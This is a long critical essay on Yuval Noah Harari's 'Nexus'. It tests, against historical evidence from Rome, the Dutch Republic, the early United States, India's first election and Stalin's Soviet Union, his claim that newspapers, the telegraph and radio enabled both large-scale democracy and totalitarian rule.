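# Yuval Noah Harari's "Nexus" on mass media, democracy and totalitarianism

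## What Harari claims about information and political systems

*Nexus* is a history of information networks by the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, who also wrote *Sapiens* and *Homo Deus*. It came out in September 2024, and a paperback with a new afterword followed in 2025. *Nexus* describes political systems as information networks, made up of people, and lately machines, and the information that passes between them, whether true or false. Harari argues that newspapers, the telegraph and radio made it possible to run a democracy of many millions of people, but also enabled the totalitarian rule of Stalin and Hitler. He argues that artificial intelligence (AI) is now changing these networks again.

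Harari makes most of his political argument in chapters 5, 9 and 10. Sameer Bajaj's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, a reader's transcription of long passages from the book, includes much of these chapters. Its wording matches the publisher's sample almost exactly where the two overlap.

### Information as connection

Harari proposes that information is "whatever connects different points into a network". Accurate information can connect people, as when 600 million watched the moon landing in 1969, but a video denying the landing also connects the people who believe it. A marching song connects soldiers without being true or false. In everyday speech, by contrast, information is about something, and good information is accurate. Some people add that more information will in time expose errors and lies, which Harari calls the naive view. His example is Louis Brandeis, the US Supreme Court justice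 who wrote in 1927 that the remedy for false speech is more speech.

Harari defines information this widely because, he argues, a theory that counts only accurate representations as information cannot account for the historical influence of astrology or the Bible. Astrology has shaped the decisions of emperors and couples, and in imperial Rome casting the horoscope of a reigning emperor was a capital offence. The Bible is wrong about human origins and the causes of epidemics, yet it has bound billions of people into religious communities.

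*Yuval Noah Harari's latest book constructs entire dystopian futures*, a review in The Spectator, objected that under this definition a piece of string tying two glasses together is information. Harari partly concedes this, writing that "Any object can be information – or not", depending on who is looking at it. He offers the definition only for the study of history, but soon applies it to zebra DNA.

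Harari's definition of information is broader than his reason for it supports. Including astrology and scripture only requires dropping the condition that information be true. Harari also drops the condition that it mean anything to anybody, so string, roads and railway lines all count as information. The claim that a political system depends on its information network is then close to the claim that it depends on connections between people, which nobody denies. The Spectator's reviewer had a similar complaint about Harari's treatment of the Cold War, which he presents as a matter of information before giving a conventional account in which many other things were at work. The problem does only limited damage to the political argument, which concerns particular inventions with known dates, so a historian can test it without accepting the definition.

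### Truth, order and self-correction

Harari argues that a human network must both discover the truth and keep order to survive. These tasks often conflict, because fictions are frequently the easier way to keep order. For example, people who admit that human beings invented their constitution can amend it more easily, but they will find it harder to make everyone revere it. Harari therefore does not expect power and wisdom to grow together. He writes that Nazi and Stalinist delusions about race and class helped those regimes make tens of millions of people act in unison.

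Self-correcting mechanisms keep a network's errors in check. These are institutions that find and repair mistakes, such as elections, independent courts, a free press and peer review. They are strongest where people gain by exposing mistakes, as scientists do, but they also breed doubt and quarrels. In the passages that Sameer Bajaj transcribed, Harari remarks that scientists can tolerate this because they leave the keeping of order to others. A chemist whose laboratory has been burgled, for example, calls the police rather than complaining to a journal.

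Harari defines political systems by how information flows through them and whether they can correct their own mistakes. Sameer Bajaj quotes him as writing that "a dictatorship is a centralized information network, lacking strong self-correcting mechanisms", while a democracy is a distributed network that has them. In a dictatorship, information flows to a hub, such as Berlin or Moscow, and propagandists present the centre as infallible. Information in a democracy travels along many independent channels, and institutions can tell the government it is wrong. Harari argues that majority rule is not enough for democracy. If 51 per cent of voters elect a government that then disenfranchises the other 49 per cent, or even 1 per cent, that government has broken a self-correcting mechanism and the result is not democratic. He treats democracy and autocracy as the ends of a continuum.

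Harari identifies democracies partly by whether they have a free press, so it is partly true by definition that democracies have one. The historical question to test is the narrower one of whether a *large* democracy could have managed with something other than newspapers.

Harari distinguishes autocracy from totalitarianism by the limits on the ruler. An autocrat faces no legal limits but many technical ones. Nero, for example, could intervene in anybody's life but had no means of managing the lives of millions of peasants. A totalitarian ruler is also free of many of these technical limits. In Sameer Bajaj's transcription, Harari defines totalitarianism as "the attempt to control" everything that anyone in the country does or says, at any hour, and potentially their thoughts and feelings too.

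These two accounts do not quite agree. If the attempt is enough, totalitarianism is much older than the telegraph. Harari himself calls the Qin Empire of ancient China a totalitarian experiment, one that ended in revolts from 209 BCE. But hardly any regime has qualified if the technical limits must really be gone. Harari needs, and seems to mean, a regime that makes the attempt and keeps it up across a large country for years.

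### The historical argument in steps

Harari spreads the argument over several chapters. In steps, it runs as follows.

1. A democracy is a conversation among its citizens, so it cannot be larger than a group that is able to hold one.
2. Before modern information technology, millions of people living across a large territory had no way to hold a conversation. Democracy was therefore confined to bands, tribes and city-states.
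3. A totalitarian ruler has to know what people everywhere are doing and get orders to them. Before modern information technology no ruler of a large state could do this for long, and so large states tended towards autocracy without total control.
4. Newspapers, from the seventeenth century on, and later the telegraph and radio removed both obstacles.
5. Large-scale democracies and large-scale totalitarian regimes appeared after these inventions and not before.
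6. The technology therefore made both possible, and human choices decided between them.
7. Because both systems rest on information technology, a major change in that technology will affect both, and AI is such a change.

In the New York Times essay *What Happens When the Bots Compete for Your Love?*, Harari (2024) writes that large-scale democracies "became feasible only after" the newspaper, the telegraph and the radio. He goes further in the interview *Yuval Noah Harari*, saying that "without these technologies, there is no conversation and there is no democracy". In the chapter on totalitarianism, as transcribed by Sameer Bajaj, he writes that "large-scale totalitarian regimes were impossible" before the telegraph and radio.

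The argument depends mostly on steps 2 and 3, since step 5 gives only an order of events, and much else changed in the same centuries. Harari's treatment of the ancient cases points to one rival explanation. He writes that Nero could not employ many officials because an agrarian economy yielded little tax, and that the Qin lacked the resources to support all the bureaucrats and soldiers they needed. If poverty was the obstacle, better communications alone would not have removed it.

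### Mass media, point-to-point channels and files

The phrase "modern information technology" covers things that work in different ways. Newspapers and broadcast radio are mass media, through which a few people address a great many, who mostly cannot answer through the same channel. The telegraph and the telephone are point-to-point channels, which link two parties. A file stores what one official has learned about a person, a field or a debt so that another official can find it later. Files long predate modern technology. Manuscrypts' *Nexus*, a review with extracts from the book, quotes Harari on the clay tablets that recorded tax payments in ancient Mesopotamia. In the twentieth century, officials had more files and could act on them faster.

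A democratic conversation across a continent needs a mass medium, or an equivalent, so that distant voters hear about the same events and arguments. The telegraph helps mainly by bringing news to newspapers. A dictator who wants to rouse or drill a population can also use mass media, but one who wants to find and arrest a particular person needs informers, files and a quick way to send orders. Harari explains the Soviet secret police's power over the army in this way, without reference to broadcasting. In Sameer Bajaj's transcription, the police had the information to arrest commanders before the commanders knew what was happening.

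Harari writes, in a sentence that Manuscrypts quotes, that newspapers and telegraphs "opened the door to" both democracy and totalitarianism. This may be true of the two technologies together, but one of them may not have helped one of the regimes. A test of the claim has to examine the effect of each technology on each kind of regime separately.

### The precedent in Friedrich and Brzezinski

The totalitarian half of Harari's thesis is old. The political scientists Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski published *Totalitarian Dictatorship and Autocracy* in 1956, with a second edition in 1965. In the second edition, they argued that totalitarian dictatorship was a new form of government that, unlike older autocracies, relied on modern technology and mass legitimation (Friedrich and Brzezinski 1965). They recognised it by six traits: an elaborate ideology, a single mass party typically under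 one man, a terroristic police, a monopoly of communications, a monopoly of weapons and a centrally directed economy. *The Totalitarian Syndrome* gives the 1965 wording of the communications trait as "a technologically conditioned, near complete control of all means of effective mass communication". Brooker reports in *Non Democratic Regimes* that Friedrich and Brzezinski pointed out a technological dimension in four of the six traits. The idea is now ordinary enough that Infoplease's general reference entry, *totalitarianism*, also ties this degree of control to modern technology.

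Harari adds an account of democracy, arguing that mass democracy and totalitarianism both arose from the same inventions. By contrast, Friedrich and Brzezinski counted mass democracy among the conditions of totalitarianism and regarded totalitarian movements as "perverted descendants" of democratic parties, according to Brooker. Harari also adds a general theory of networks and self-correction and extends the argument to AI.

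In *The General Characteristics of Totalitarian Dictatorship*, Friedrich and Brzezinski (1969) called such rule "the adaptation of autocracy to twentieth-century industrial society". Industrial society includes factories and weapons as well as radio sets. They also noted that the regimes sent out thousands of speakers to agitate face to face, a method that needs no modern technology. Their list of traits doesn't prove that mass media were necessary, because it makes control of mass communication part of the definition of "totalitarian". A regime without mass media could therefore not display the full set of traits, whatever it did to its subjects.

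### Three claims of different strength

To call a technology important to a regime can mean at least three things, and the evidence that would count against each is different.

The weakest claim is that the technology was an enabling condition, meaning that the regime could not exist without it but that the technology alone does not bring the regime about. Harari asserts this of the past with little hedging, using the word "impossible". One clear case of a large democracy that lasted without newspapers or anything like them would refute the claim, as would a large state that kept its whole population under close control without the telegraph or radio. Countries that had the technology and became neither democratic nor totalitarian are no evidence against it. If large democracies could have managed without newspapers, only more clumsily, then the claim is false as Harari states it, and only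 the milder claim that newspapers made such democracies easier to run would hold.

A stronger claim is that the more a mass medium spread, the more it strengthened the system a country already had. The effect would have to depend on the system, since the same radio is supposed to serve both. More newspapers would make a democracy more democratic, and more radio sets would make a dictatorship more total. Harari does not state this rule, but he comes near it when he writes about the popes. In the passage that Sameer Bajaj transcribed, the eighteenth-century pope had little control over the worldwide Church, whereas John Paul II could speak by radio to millions of Catholics, and no bishop could twist his words. Figures for newspaper circulation and radio ownership can be used to test the claim. They would count against it if control did not grow as the medium reached more people, or if control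 had grown before the medium arrived.

Harari rejects the strongest claim about radio, that it favoured one kind of regime over the other. In Sameer Bajaj's transcription, he writes that radio caused neither Stalinist totalitarianism nor American democracy, and that "Technology only creates new opportunities", among which people choose. He also insists in the prologue that history is not deterministic. He was less neutral in *Why technology favors tyranny* (Harari, 2019), a repost of a 2018 essay, where he wrote that "the technology that favored democracy is changing". This implies that the older technology did favour one kind of regime.

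On AI, Harari moves back towards that position. In chapter 10, again as quoted by Sameer Bajaj, he writes that "AI could tilt the technological balance of power in favor of totalitarianism". He argues that a flood of data overwhelms human officials and leads them into errors but tends to make an AI more efficient, so collecting all information in one place is no longer a handicap. He hedges this with "could" and "seems", and warns dictators that an AI might take power from them because it is an agent rather than a channel. He also writes that if democracies collapse, the cause will probably be a human failure to regulate the technology rather than technological inevitability.

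A technology can make one outcome more likely in this way and still leave people free to prevent it. But making an outcome more likely is more than offering an opportunity, so if Harari is right about AI, his sentence about technology and opportunities cannot hold for every technology.

Testing the third claim requires comparing dictatorships with democracies. A dictatorship that uses AI well is weak evidence for it, because democracies use AI too. The claim fails if democracies with similar access to AI gain about as much as dictatorships, or more. Proof that both regimes needed newspapers and radio would not support the claim, because it would not show which of them AI favours.

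## Were newspapers necessary for large-scale democracy?

Harari bases his case for newspapers on the idea that democracy is a conversation, which the people of a large state could not hold before print. In the interview *Yuval Noah Harari*, he says that people in the ancient world had to gather in the main square to talk. This was possible in Athens, where he estimates that 25 to 30 per cent of adults had full political rights.

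Harari's main ancient example is Rome. The Romans expelled their last king in 509 BCE and divided power among two annually elected consuls, the Senate, the popular assembly and the tribunes. In Sameer Bajaj's transcription, Harari writes that these institutions lost power as Rome extended citizenship to Latins, Italians, Gauls and Syrians, until the Caesar family established autocratic rule in the late first century BCE. He argues that "democracy was simply unworkable" given the size of the empire and the technology of the time, so he does not blame the emperors.

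Harari also discusses the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, a large state whose nobles elected their kings. Royal elections there in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries usually drew between 3,000 and 7,000 voters, though 11,271 took part in 1669. Harari argues that newspapers then created a better informed and more engaged public, first in the Netherlands and later around the world. By 1824 a quarter of adults in the United States could vote. The country had over 1.5 million slaves, more than its number of voters, but Harari still thinks it was probably the most democratic large society of its day. He argues that modern information technology and a free press helped its self-correcting mechanisms survive as it expanded to the Pacific.

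### Distance and representation

*When Distance Mattered*, by the political scientist David Stasavage (2010), provides good evidence that geographic scale strongly affected the form of political representation in Europe. Stasavage combined data on representative assemblies with maps of state borders and populations between 1250 and 1750. When travel and communication were expensive, compact states could sustain an active assembly much more easily.

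This evidence concerns assemblies rather than public debate. Delegates had to travel to the assembly, and the people who sent them had to find out what they did there. Newspapers help with the second problem but not the first, which requires better roads.

Representation also weakens the argument that millions of people cannot govern themselves because they cannot all talk together. If citizens send delegates, only the delegates have to meet. Stasavage (2020), in *The Decline and Rise of Democracy*, calls representation an adaptation to the problem of scale but not a solution, since voters still had to keep watch on distant delegates. The Huron of North America, for example, had councils for each village, each tribe and the whole confederacy. According to a Cato Institute review of the book, the confederacy's decisions did not bind the individual tribes.

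Europeans used representation across large territories long before they had newspapers. Van Zanden, Buringh and Bosker's *The rise and decline of European parliaments, 1188–1789* shows that parliaments began in Spain in the twelfth century and spread across Latin Europe between 1200 and 1500. They then lost influence in southern and central Europe but gained it in the Netherlands and Britain. These parliaments were not democratic, but they obliged kings to bargain with some of their subjects. The divergence began around 1500, a century before the first newspaper, so newspapers did not start it, though they could have reinforced it.

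Stasavage offers a different explanation of why some rulers had to govern by consent. He calls the older system, in which a ruler governs jointly with a council or assembly, early democracy. Modern democracy has competitive elections and universal suffrage, but most people take part only at election time. Early democracy was more likely in small societies, where rulers did not know how much their subjects produced, and where subjects could leave or the ruler badly needed them to fight. Rulers who had a bureaucracy to measure harvests and collect taxes could do without assemblies. Writing helped such bureaucracies, so this advance in information technology often weakened early democracy.

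Harari and Stasavage both treat information as important, but Harari focuses on what citizens knew about politics and Stasavage on what rulers knew about citizens. Stasavage argues that imperial China was autocratic mainly because its officials could tax people without consulting them, and newspapers would not necessarily have changed that.

### The fall of the Roman Republic

Harari cites Plato and Aristotle for the view that democracy can work only in a small city-state. But Aristotle argued in the *Politics* that any well-governed city, democratic or not, had to be small enough for citizens to know one another's characters and for a herald to make himself heard.

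Harari's account of Roman citizenship also has a problem with dates. Most Syrians became citizens only in 212 CE, when the emperor Caracalla extended citizenship to nearly all free inhabitants of the empire. By then the republic had been gone for more than two centuries. Only the earlier extension of citizenship to the Italians, after they rebelled in 91 BCE, could have mattered to the republic.

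That enlargement did strain the system. The census of 70–69 BCE counted about 910,000 adult male citizens, who could vote only in person at Rome. On a generous modern estimate, the main voting enclosure there held 70,000 people, or 8 per cent of those citizens. Local polling places or elected delegates, which required no new technology, would have enabled a farmer in the Po valley to vote, but a newspaper would not. According to the Roman biographer Suetonius, Augustus later let town councillors in his Italian colonies send sealed votes to Rome.

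Historians of the period usually put more weight on armies, conquest and inequality. Conquest made the aristocracy rich and brought in large numbers of slaves, while many poor citizens wanted land. In 133 BCE a group of senators and their followers killed the tribune Tiberius Gracchus, who had passed a land reform. The historian P. A. Brunt stressed that generals later recruited poor men who depended on them for land after discharge. Sulla led such an army against Rome in 88 BCE, and Caesar did the same in 49 BCE. Erich Gruen, in *The Last Generation of the Roman Republic* (1974), argued instead that the Republic's institutions were working tolerably well until civil war destroyed them. Rome's size plays a part in some of these explanations because distant wars kept soldiers under one commander for years, not because public conversation broke down.

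*The Fantastical Scenarios of Yuval Noah Harari*, a review in Reason, objects that Harari's explanation of the Roman Republic's fall leaves out the failure of land reform and the political brinkmanship of the time. It also reverses his explanation, arguing that the republic fell partly because its information networks were strong. During his nine years of fighting in Gaul, Caesar stayed in the public mind by sending home his *Commentaries*, which people probably read aloud to large audiences.

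The example is good evidence that faster communication can help a would-be dictator, but weaker evidence that Rome had the kind of network Harari says it lacked, because Caesar's audience could not answer him or compare his account with a rival's. As Reason's reviewer notes, Harari sometimes makes only the milder claim that Rome could not have supported a mass democracy across the whole empire. That may well be true, but the fall of the republic is poor evidence for it, since the Romans never tried to build such a democracy.

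### The early newspapers

In *The Invention of News*, the historian Andrew Pettegree (2014) traces the first newspaper to Johann Carolus, a Strasbourg book dealer who in 1605 began printing the newsletter he had been selling in handwritten copies. Early newspapers printed short reports of wars and diplomacy without headlines or explanation, and many readers found them baffling. Pettegree writes that newspapers became a major influence on opinion only at the end of the eighteenth century. Until then, most people got much of their news by word of mouth, and most political argument appeared in pamphlets.

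The spread of newspapers in the seventeenth century does not match the spread of popular government. Princes ruled most of the German lands, yet publishers there founded around 200 titles by 1700 and printed some 70 million copies. France, with close to 20 million people, had a single weekly, the *Gazette*, from the 1630s until the mid-century rebellion. Cardinal Richelieu, the king's chief minister, gave its publisher a monopoly, and the paper praised the king to readers throughout the country. According to an interview from the University of Groningen (2021), French readers preferred French-language papers from the Netherlands because censorship in France was so strict.

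The Netherlands is Harari's first example of newspapers changing politics, and the Dutch did read them widely. Der Weduwen (2017) estimates in *Politics, Public and the Periodical Press in the Low Countries* that around 60 per cent of Dutch men and 40 per cent of women could read by the mid-seventeenth century. One issue cost about a stuiver, roughly the price of a litre of beer, and in Groningen a customer could read it in the bookshop for half price. In the 1680s the French ambassador complained that everyone read the papers.

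But these papers contained little about Dutch politics. Der Weduwen writes that citizens used pamphlets and petitions to express dissent, and he calls the society "undemocratic", though it depended on elaborate systems of consent. Even in the mid-eighteenth century, the Amsterdam clerk Jan de Boer, who subscribed to two papers, took only about 16 per cent of the news in his diary from newspapers. He learned most of his Dutch news from friends and neighbours. Der Weduwen does not conclude that the papers were politically unimportant, because foreign wars had repeatedly set off constitutional crises in the republic and readers had good reason to follow those wars.

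The Dutch Republic is a poor case for showing what newspapers could do. Its provinces had renounced their Spanish king in 1581, almost four decades before the first Dutch newspaper. The republic was also compact and urban, so Stasavage would expect it to have an active assembly even without newspapers.

### The American post office

The United States is a much better case for Harari, because it was large and its founders worried about its size. In 1791 James Madison wrote that the circulation of newspapers was "equivalent to a contraction of territorial limits", which is close to Harari's argument. Madison said the same of good roads, domestic commerce and representatives who travelled between the capital and their voters.

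Congress acted on this idea the following year. Richard John, in *Spreading the News* (1995), describes how the Post Office Act of 1792 let a newspaper travel up to 100 miles for one cent and any greater distance for a cent and a half, while a one-sheet letter cost between 6 and 25 cents. Editors could exchange papers with one another for free, so a printer in Ohio could fill columns with news from Washington. By 1832 newspapers made up as much as 95 per cent of the weight of the mail but brought in only about 15 per cent of the revenue, so letter writers were in effect subsidizing voters' newspapers.

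Paul Starr argues in *The Creation of the Media* (2004) that political choices determined how communications technology developed. Britain and the United States had similar printing presses, but Britain taxed each copy of a newspaper from 1712 to 1855, which kept prices high and readership small, while the American government subsidised newspaper delivery.

Stasavage traces American self-government further back. In the Cato Institute's summary, colonial governors had to consult the settlers because labour was scarce, land was plentiful and discontented people could move away. Virginia's assembly first met in 1619, more than a century before the colony had a newspaper. But Virginia then had perhaps a thousand colonists, so its assembly does not show that a union of millions could have governed itself without newspapers.

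Harari could accept nearly all of this. He claims that newspapers were an enabling condition for large-scale democracy, and they could be one even if they needed subsidies, assemblies and free land to have any effect. Congress's heavy spending on newspaper distribution even suggests that its members shared his view. John's evidence suggests, though, that the enabling condition was a press together with a cheap national post, since most papers would have stayed local without the post. The American case also did not depend on two other technologies that Harari usually lists, because neither the public electric telegraph nor radio existed in 1824.

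Turnout in presidential elections rose from about 27 per cent of eligible voters in 1824 to about 57 per cent in 1828, although no new medium had appeared in between. More states had let voters choose the presidential electors, the contest was closer in many places, and Andrew Jackson's supporters had begun to build a national party. The rise suggests that political organisation could add a lot to turnout. Jackson's supporters organised largely through newspapers, but the mere existence of newspapers had not been enough to bring people to the polls.

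### India's first general election

India's first general election, held between October 1951 and February 1952, is a harder test of the idea that large-scale democracy needs newspapers. About 173 million people could vote, but the 1951 census counted only about 18 per cent of the population as literate. India's Press Commission put the circulation of all daily newspapers at about 2.5 million at the time, or about one copy for every 70 voters. The country had fewer than a million licensed radio sets.

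Turnout was about 45 per cent, so some 78 million people voted. If electors were as literate as the population as a whole, about 31 million of them could read. Even if they had all voted, at least 47 million voters could not have read a newspaper. Reading aloud cannot easily close the gap, because if ten people had read or heard each copy, the daily press would have reached 25 million people, about a seventh of the electorate.

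Parties and officials found other ways to reach voters. Each candidate had a separate ballot box marked with a picture, such as a pair of bullocks for the Congress party. Ramachandra Guha writes in *India after Gandhi* (2007) that the prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, travelled about 25,000 miles during the campaign and spoke to some 20 million people, eight times the number of newspapers the country printed each day.

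This refutes the claim that most voters in a large democracy must read newspapers or own a radio, but not the claim that such a democracy needs newspapers at all. The organisers in the towns read newspapers and used the telegraph and the railways before explaining the election to villagers. India, with 2.5 million papers a day, may have been able to hold a national debate because party workers carried it further by word of mouth. Its democracy has also lasted, with competitive elections ever since, apart from the suspension of normal politics between 1975 and 1977.

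Refuting the stronger claim, that newspapers were necessary, would require an example of a large democracy without a regular press, and there is no modern one. By the time states began giving most adults the vote, nearly all of them had newspapers, but they also had railways, schools, parties and growing economies. It is therefore hard to tell from the historical record which of these a large democracy could have done without.

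### Poland-Lithuania and the continuum

The Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth comes closest to a counterexample. Its nobles began electing kings in person in 1573, and local assemblies chose deputies to a national parliament. The country's first newspaper appeared in 1661 and lasted only a few months. In Sameer Bajaj's transcription, Harari replies that "Democracy is never a matter of all or nothing", and that the Commonwealth explored a new part of the continuum between democracy and autocracy.

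Harari reasonably treats democracy as a matter of degree, but his claim that large-scale democracy was impossible before newspapers needs a threshold for what counts as democratic. Without one, he can describe any early case as not democratic enough and any later case as democratic by the standards of its time.

If a large-scale democracy is a big state in which at least a quarter of adults can vote, the United States of 1824 just qualifies on Harari's figures. Poland-Lithuania does not, because only noblemen could vote and nobles made up no more than about a tenth of the population. But this definition also excludes the Dutch Republic and eighteenth-century England. Harari names these two countries in the interview *Yuval Noah Harari* as places where newspapers and the first large-scale democracies arose together. In most of Holland's towns, sitting councillors chose new members themselves,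 and in England fewer than one adult in ten had the vote.

A threshold low enough to include England would probably include Poland-Lithuania again, which had been electing kings for almost ninety years before it had a newspaper. Harari can still claim that newspapers were necessary if he adopts the higher threshold, but he would have to give up his Dutch and English examples and start the history of large-scale democracy in the United States.

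## Were radio, the telegraph and files necessary for totalitarian rule?

Harari contrasts Stalin and Hitler, who had modern technology, with the Qin, who unified China in 221 BCE and sought total control without it. In a passage that a reader transcribed on the Chinese review site Douban, he writes that by 1928 the Soviet state had officials, party functionaries and police informants in every village. They were "always just a telegram or phone call away from Moscow", and what they learned about suspicious people went into a national system of card catalogues. Harari thinks this made it feasible for Stalin to seek control over the whole of Soviet life.

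### The Qin Empire

In Sameer Bajaj's transcription, Harari gives several reasons for the collapse of the Qin. The regime had too few officials and soldiers, and slow communications prevented it from controlling every town from the capital. Military regimentation damaged the economy, harsh laws and heavy taxes caused resentment, and the regime was hostile to regional elites. The Han dynasty, which reunited China after several years of war, left much more to provincial aristocrats and local communities.

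The Han ruled for about four centuries with much the same technology, which suggests that ancient empires lasted longer if they demanded less of their subjects. But taxes and forced labour could have caused the revolts against the Qin by themselves, so slow communications may not have brought the dynasty down. According to the Han historian Sima Qian, the first rebels were conscripts who expected to be executed for arriving late after heavy rain delayed them.

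Even without the telegraph, Qin officials registered households, grouped them in fives, and made neighbours share the punishment for one another's crimes if they failed to report them. Compulsory informing is therefore much older than modern technology.

### Collectivisation and the spread of radio

Harari writes, in Sameer Bajaj's transcription, that Bolshevik totalitarianism was evident "from the very first days of the revolution", in 1917. But regular radio programmes began only in the autumn of 1924, according to *How Russia Learned to Listen* (Lovell, 2011), so radio cannot have been necessary for the beginnings of the system. Harari could reply that the Bolsheviks had totalitarian ambitions in 1917 and acquired the means later. They did have newspapers and the telegraph from the start.

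The collectivisation of farming is a better test because it is Harari's main example of total control in practice. The state made peasant families hand over their land, animals and tools to collective farms, which took orders from Moscow. The share of peasant households belonging to these farms rose from 4 per cent in June 1929 to 57 per cent by March 1930.

Most peasants who heard radio heard it through loudspeakers wired to a local exchange. Lovell reports that the Nizhny Novgorod region had just over 4,500 of these wired points in October 1929 and nearly 44,000 two years later. The rush into the collective farms took place in the first five months of that period, so much of the new network was probably built too late to affect it. Even in 1931 the region averaged one point for every 35 families, and the poorer Chuvash republic one for every 79. People usually listened together in reading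 rooms, clubs and squares, so one loudspeaker could serve a village, but many villages must have had none.

The state relied instead on people it sent to the countryside. *Social disorder, mass repression, and the NKVD during the 1930s* (Shearer, 2001) lists special police units, party envoys and gangs of urban factory workers among those who carried out the campaign.

Harari gives the share of households on collective farms as 57 per cent in March 1930 and 97 per cent in 1937, but leaves out a collapse in between. In March 1930 Stalin published an article in *Pravda*, "Dizzy with Success", which blamed local officials for using too much force. So many peasants then left the collective farms that fewer than a quarter of households remained by the autumn. Lynne Viola's *Peasant Rebels under Stalin* (1996) cites police counts of more than 13,000 mass disturbances in 1930, with over two million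 participants. Some peasants used Stalin's article to argue against the officials in their own village. The state eventually won through taxes, deportations and the seizure of grain.

This history supports a modest version of Harari's claim. Moscow used newspapers, telegrams and railways to raise or lower the pressure on a whole country within weeks, which the Qin could not have done. Radio contributed little at this stage.

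### Police, telephones and card files

Shearer's research in Soviet archives shows that the countryside had few police and undercover agents, which contradicts the picture of an informant in every village with a line to Moscow. In 1930 the Russian republic, by far the largest part of the Soviet Union, had only 12,887 policemen for all its rural areas. Plans called for at least two undercover agents in each village, but most rural forces had one for an entire district. The political police, then called the OGPU, had between 25,000 and 28,000 staff nationwide, and nearly a third of rural districts had a single OGPU officer. Many district forces had at most one horse.

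Telephones were also scarce. In a 1932 report, police in Western Siberia complained that most outlying stations had no telephone contact with their headquarters. Ordinary villages were probably no better connected.

Police chiefs wrote many of these reports to ask for money, so they had a reason to stress shortages. The reports also did not include every party member or unpaid informer. The regular police grew from about 87,000 in 1930 to more than 213,000 in 1940. But in 1936 Genrikh Iagoda, head of the NKVD, the ministry that had absorbed both police forces, reported that rural areas were still beyond effective policing.

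The card files worked unevenly. In 1933 the Soviet government introduced internal passports, and each police precinct was supposed to keep a card index of residents. By August 1934 the police had issued about 27 million passports in the Russian republic. Peasants generally did not receive them, according to EHRI, a Holocaust research network, so the index missed most of the rural population. In the towns, the police often lacked the staff to keep it up to date.

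Soviet police fell back on raids of markets, railway stations and cheap lodging houses, which brought in close to 266,000 people in 1935. In the last five months of 1933, special tribunals in the Russian republic handled 24,369 people arrested under the passport rules and freed nearly 17,000 of them. Officers who knew where their suspects were would have had less need to arrest people this way. Germany had much older population registers, but Frohman (2020) argues in *Population Registration in Germany, 1842–1945* that paper records also limited what administrators and police there could do with the information.

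The political police also kept lists of people they considered dangerous, such as former kulaks (peasants whom the state classed as rich), tsarist officers and members of banned parties. Khlevniuk (2015), in *Top Down vs. Bottom-up*, writes that these lists supplied the basic intelligence for the mass arrests of the Great Terror of 1937–38, and that officers then tortured prisoners into naming their friends, relatives and neighbours. A file could therefore be useful to the police without being accurate or complete, as long as it contained enough names to begin the arrests.

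### The dispute over Stalin's control

The American historian J. Arch Getty argued that the Soviet centre was much weaker than the word "totalitarian" implies. In *Origins of the Great Purges* (1985) he described a party whose provincial branches often ignored Moscow and whose membership records were so disordered that its leaders struggled to work out who was a member.

Getty later argued that regional party secretaries helped push Stalin into the Terror. In Khlevniuk's critical summary of this argument, Stalin planned elections with several candidates in 1937 to use against the secretaries. They feared losing, and pressed him to drop the plan and approve mass arrests of their potential opponents.

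Khlevniuk replies that nobody has found evidence that Stalin intended to hold free elections, or that the secretaries could dictate terms to him. Of the 58 leading regional secretaries, 24 had lost their posts by July 1937, when the mass operations began, and almost all the others lost theirs by the end of the year. Most were arrested and shot. Getty's main example was a request from Western Siberia for repression, which the Politburo approved on 28 June. But on 2 June the NKVD leadership in Moscow had already told its Siberian chief to pursue the matter.

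The orders also came from the centre. Order No. 00447, which the Politburo approved on 31 July 1937, gave each region a quota of arrests and executions. The first plan was to arrest about 270,000 people and execute 76,000 of them, and regions needed Moscow's consent to exceed their quotas. From October 1936 to November 1938 the police arrested 1.7 million people, and 740,000 received death sentences.

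Khlevniuk has the better case on who started the Terror, but this does not refute the evidence that records were poor and police were thinly spread. Stalin could order hundreds of thousands of deaths without knowing what most of his subjects were doing. The killing also failed to produce the social order he wanted. According to Times Higher Education's review of *Policing Stalin's Socialism*, a later book by Shearer, police in the late 1930s reported as much social disorder as they had before the Terror.

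The quotas are some of the best evidence that the telegraph mattered. Moscow and the regional police chiefs exchanged coded messages about them, and an exchange by train with the Pacific coast would have taken more than two weeks. Harari also points out that no Soviet provincial governor or commander of a Red Army front ever rebelled, and he gives the secret police much of the credit. Fast communications must have helped, but so did railways, which Moscow could use to send troops to a disloyal province. However, the tsars had a national telegraph network for decades and did not attempt this kind of control. The telegraph may have been necessary for Stalin's rule, but that rule also required a mass party and a revolutionary programme.

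### Radio and arrests

*Transmitting Terror* (Mehmood, Prokhorskoy and Voth, 2026) examines a separate question, whether radio increased repression, using data on 717 counties from 1920 to 1940. It counts arrests in a database of about two million victims compiled by Memorial, the Russian human rights organisation, and estimates how well each county could receive long-wave broadcasts each year.

The government might have built transmitters where it expected trouble or where industry was growing, so simply comparing places with good and bad reception could mislead. Mehmood and colleagues therefore used differences in how well the ground conducts radio waves. Soviet planners calculated coverage with one average figure for the whole country, so they did not choose which counties would get better reception because of their ground. The study also compared each county with itself over time and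 controlled for factories, power stations, universities and distance to labour camps.

Counties with a signal one standard deviation stronger, roughly the typical difference between counties, had about 40 per cent more arrests, and the proportion of victims who were executed was about a fifth higher. Signals too weak to hear had no effect, which makes it more likely that the broadcasts themselves mattered. The effect took about five years to reach full size after a county gained reception.

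The direction of the result held up in many checks, but its size is uncertain. The introduction gives an increase of a third instead of 40 per cent. The main regression's coefficient of 0.011 per decibel, combined with a standard deviation of about 59 decibels, implies roughly 90 per cent more arrests. Many counties had no recorded arrests in some years, and estimates based on logarithms can depend heavily on the small number that replaces each zero. Mehmood and colleagues estimate that radio accounted for 150,000 to 200,000 executions in the Great Terror, but this figure deserves little weight.

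Even a large effect would not show that the Terror required radio, because all these counties belonged to the same dictatorship, with the same party, police and quotas. The comparison can show only whether better reception made repression worse. County-years with weak signals still accounted for 23 per cent of arrests and 13 per cent of executions. Mehmood and colleagues also found no clear effect on arrests before 1931, when a new committee centralised Soviet broadcasting. By then the state had driven millions of peasants into collective farms.

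The study also casts doubt on the idea that radio, which carried no information back to Moscow, worked by giving the regime better information. If radio had helped the police to identify real opponents, later courts should have found fewer mistakes where reception was good. Instead, after Stalin's death, the authorities cleared about 35 per cent of the victims from the quarter of counties with the strongest signals, and 25 per cent of those from the quarter with the weakest. Clearing someone's name was partly a political decision, so it is an imperfect measure of innocence.

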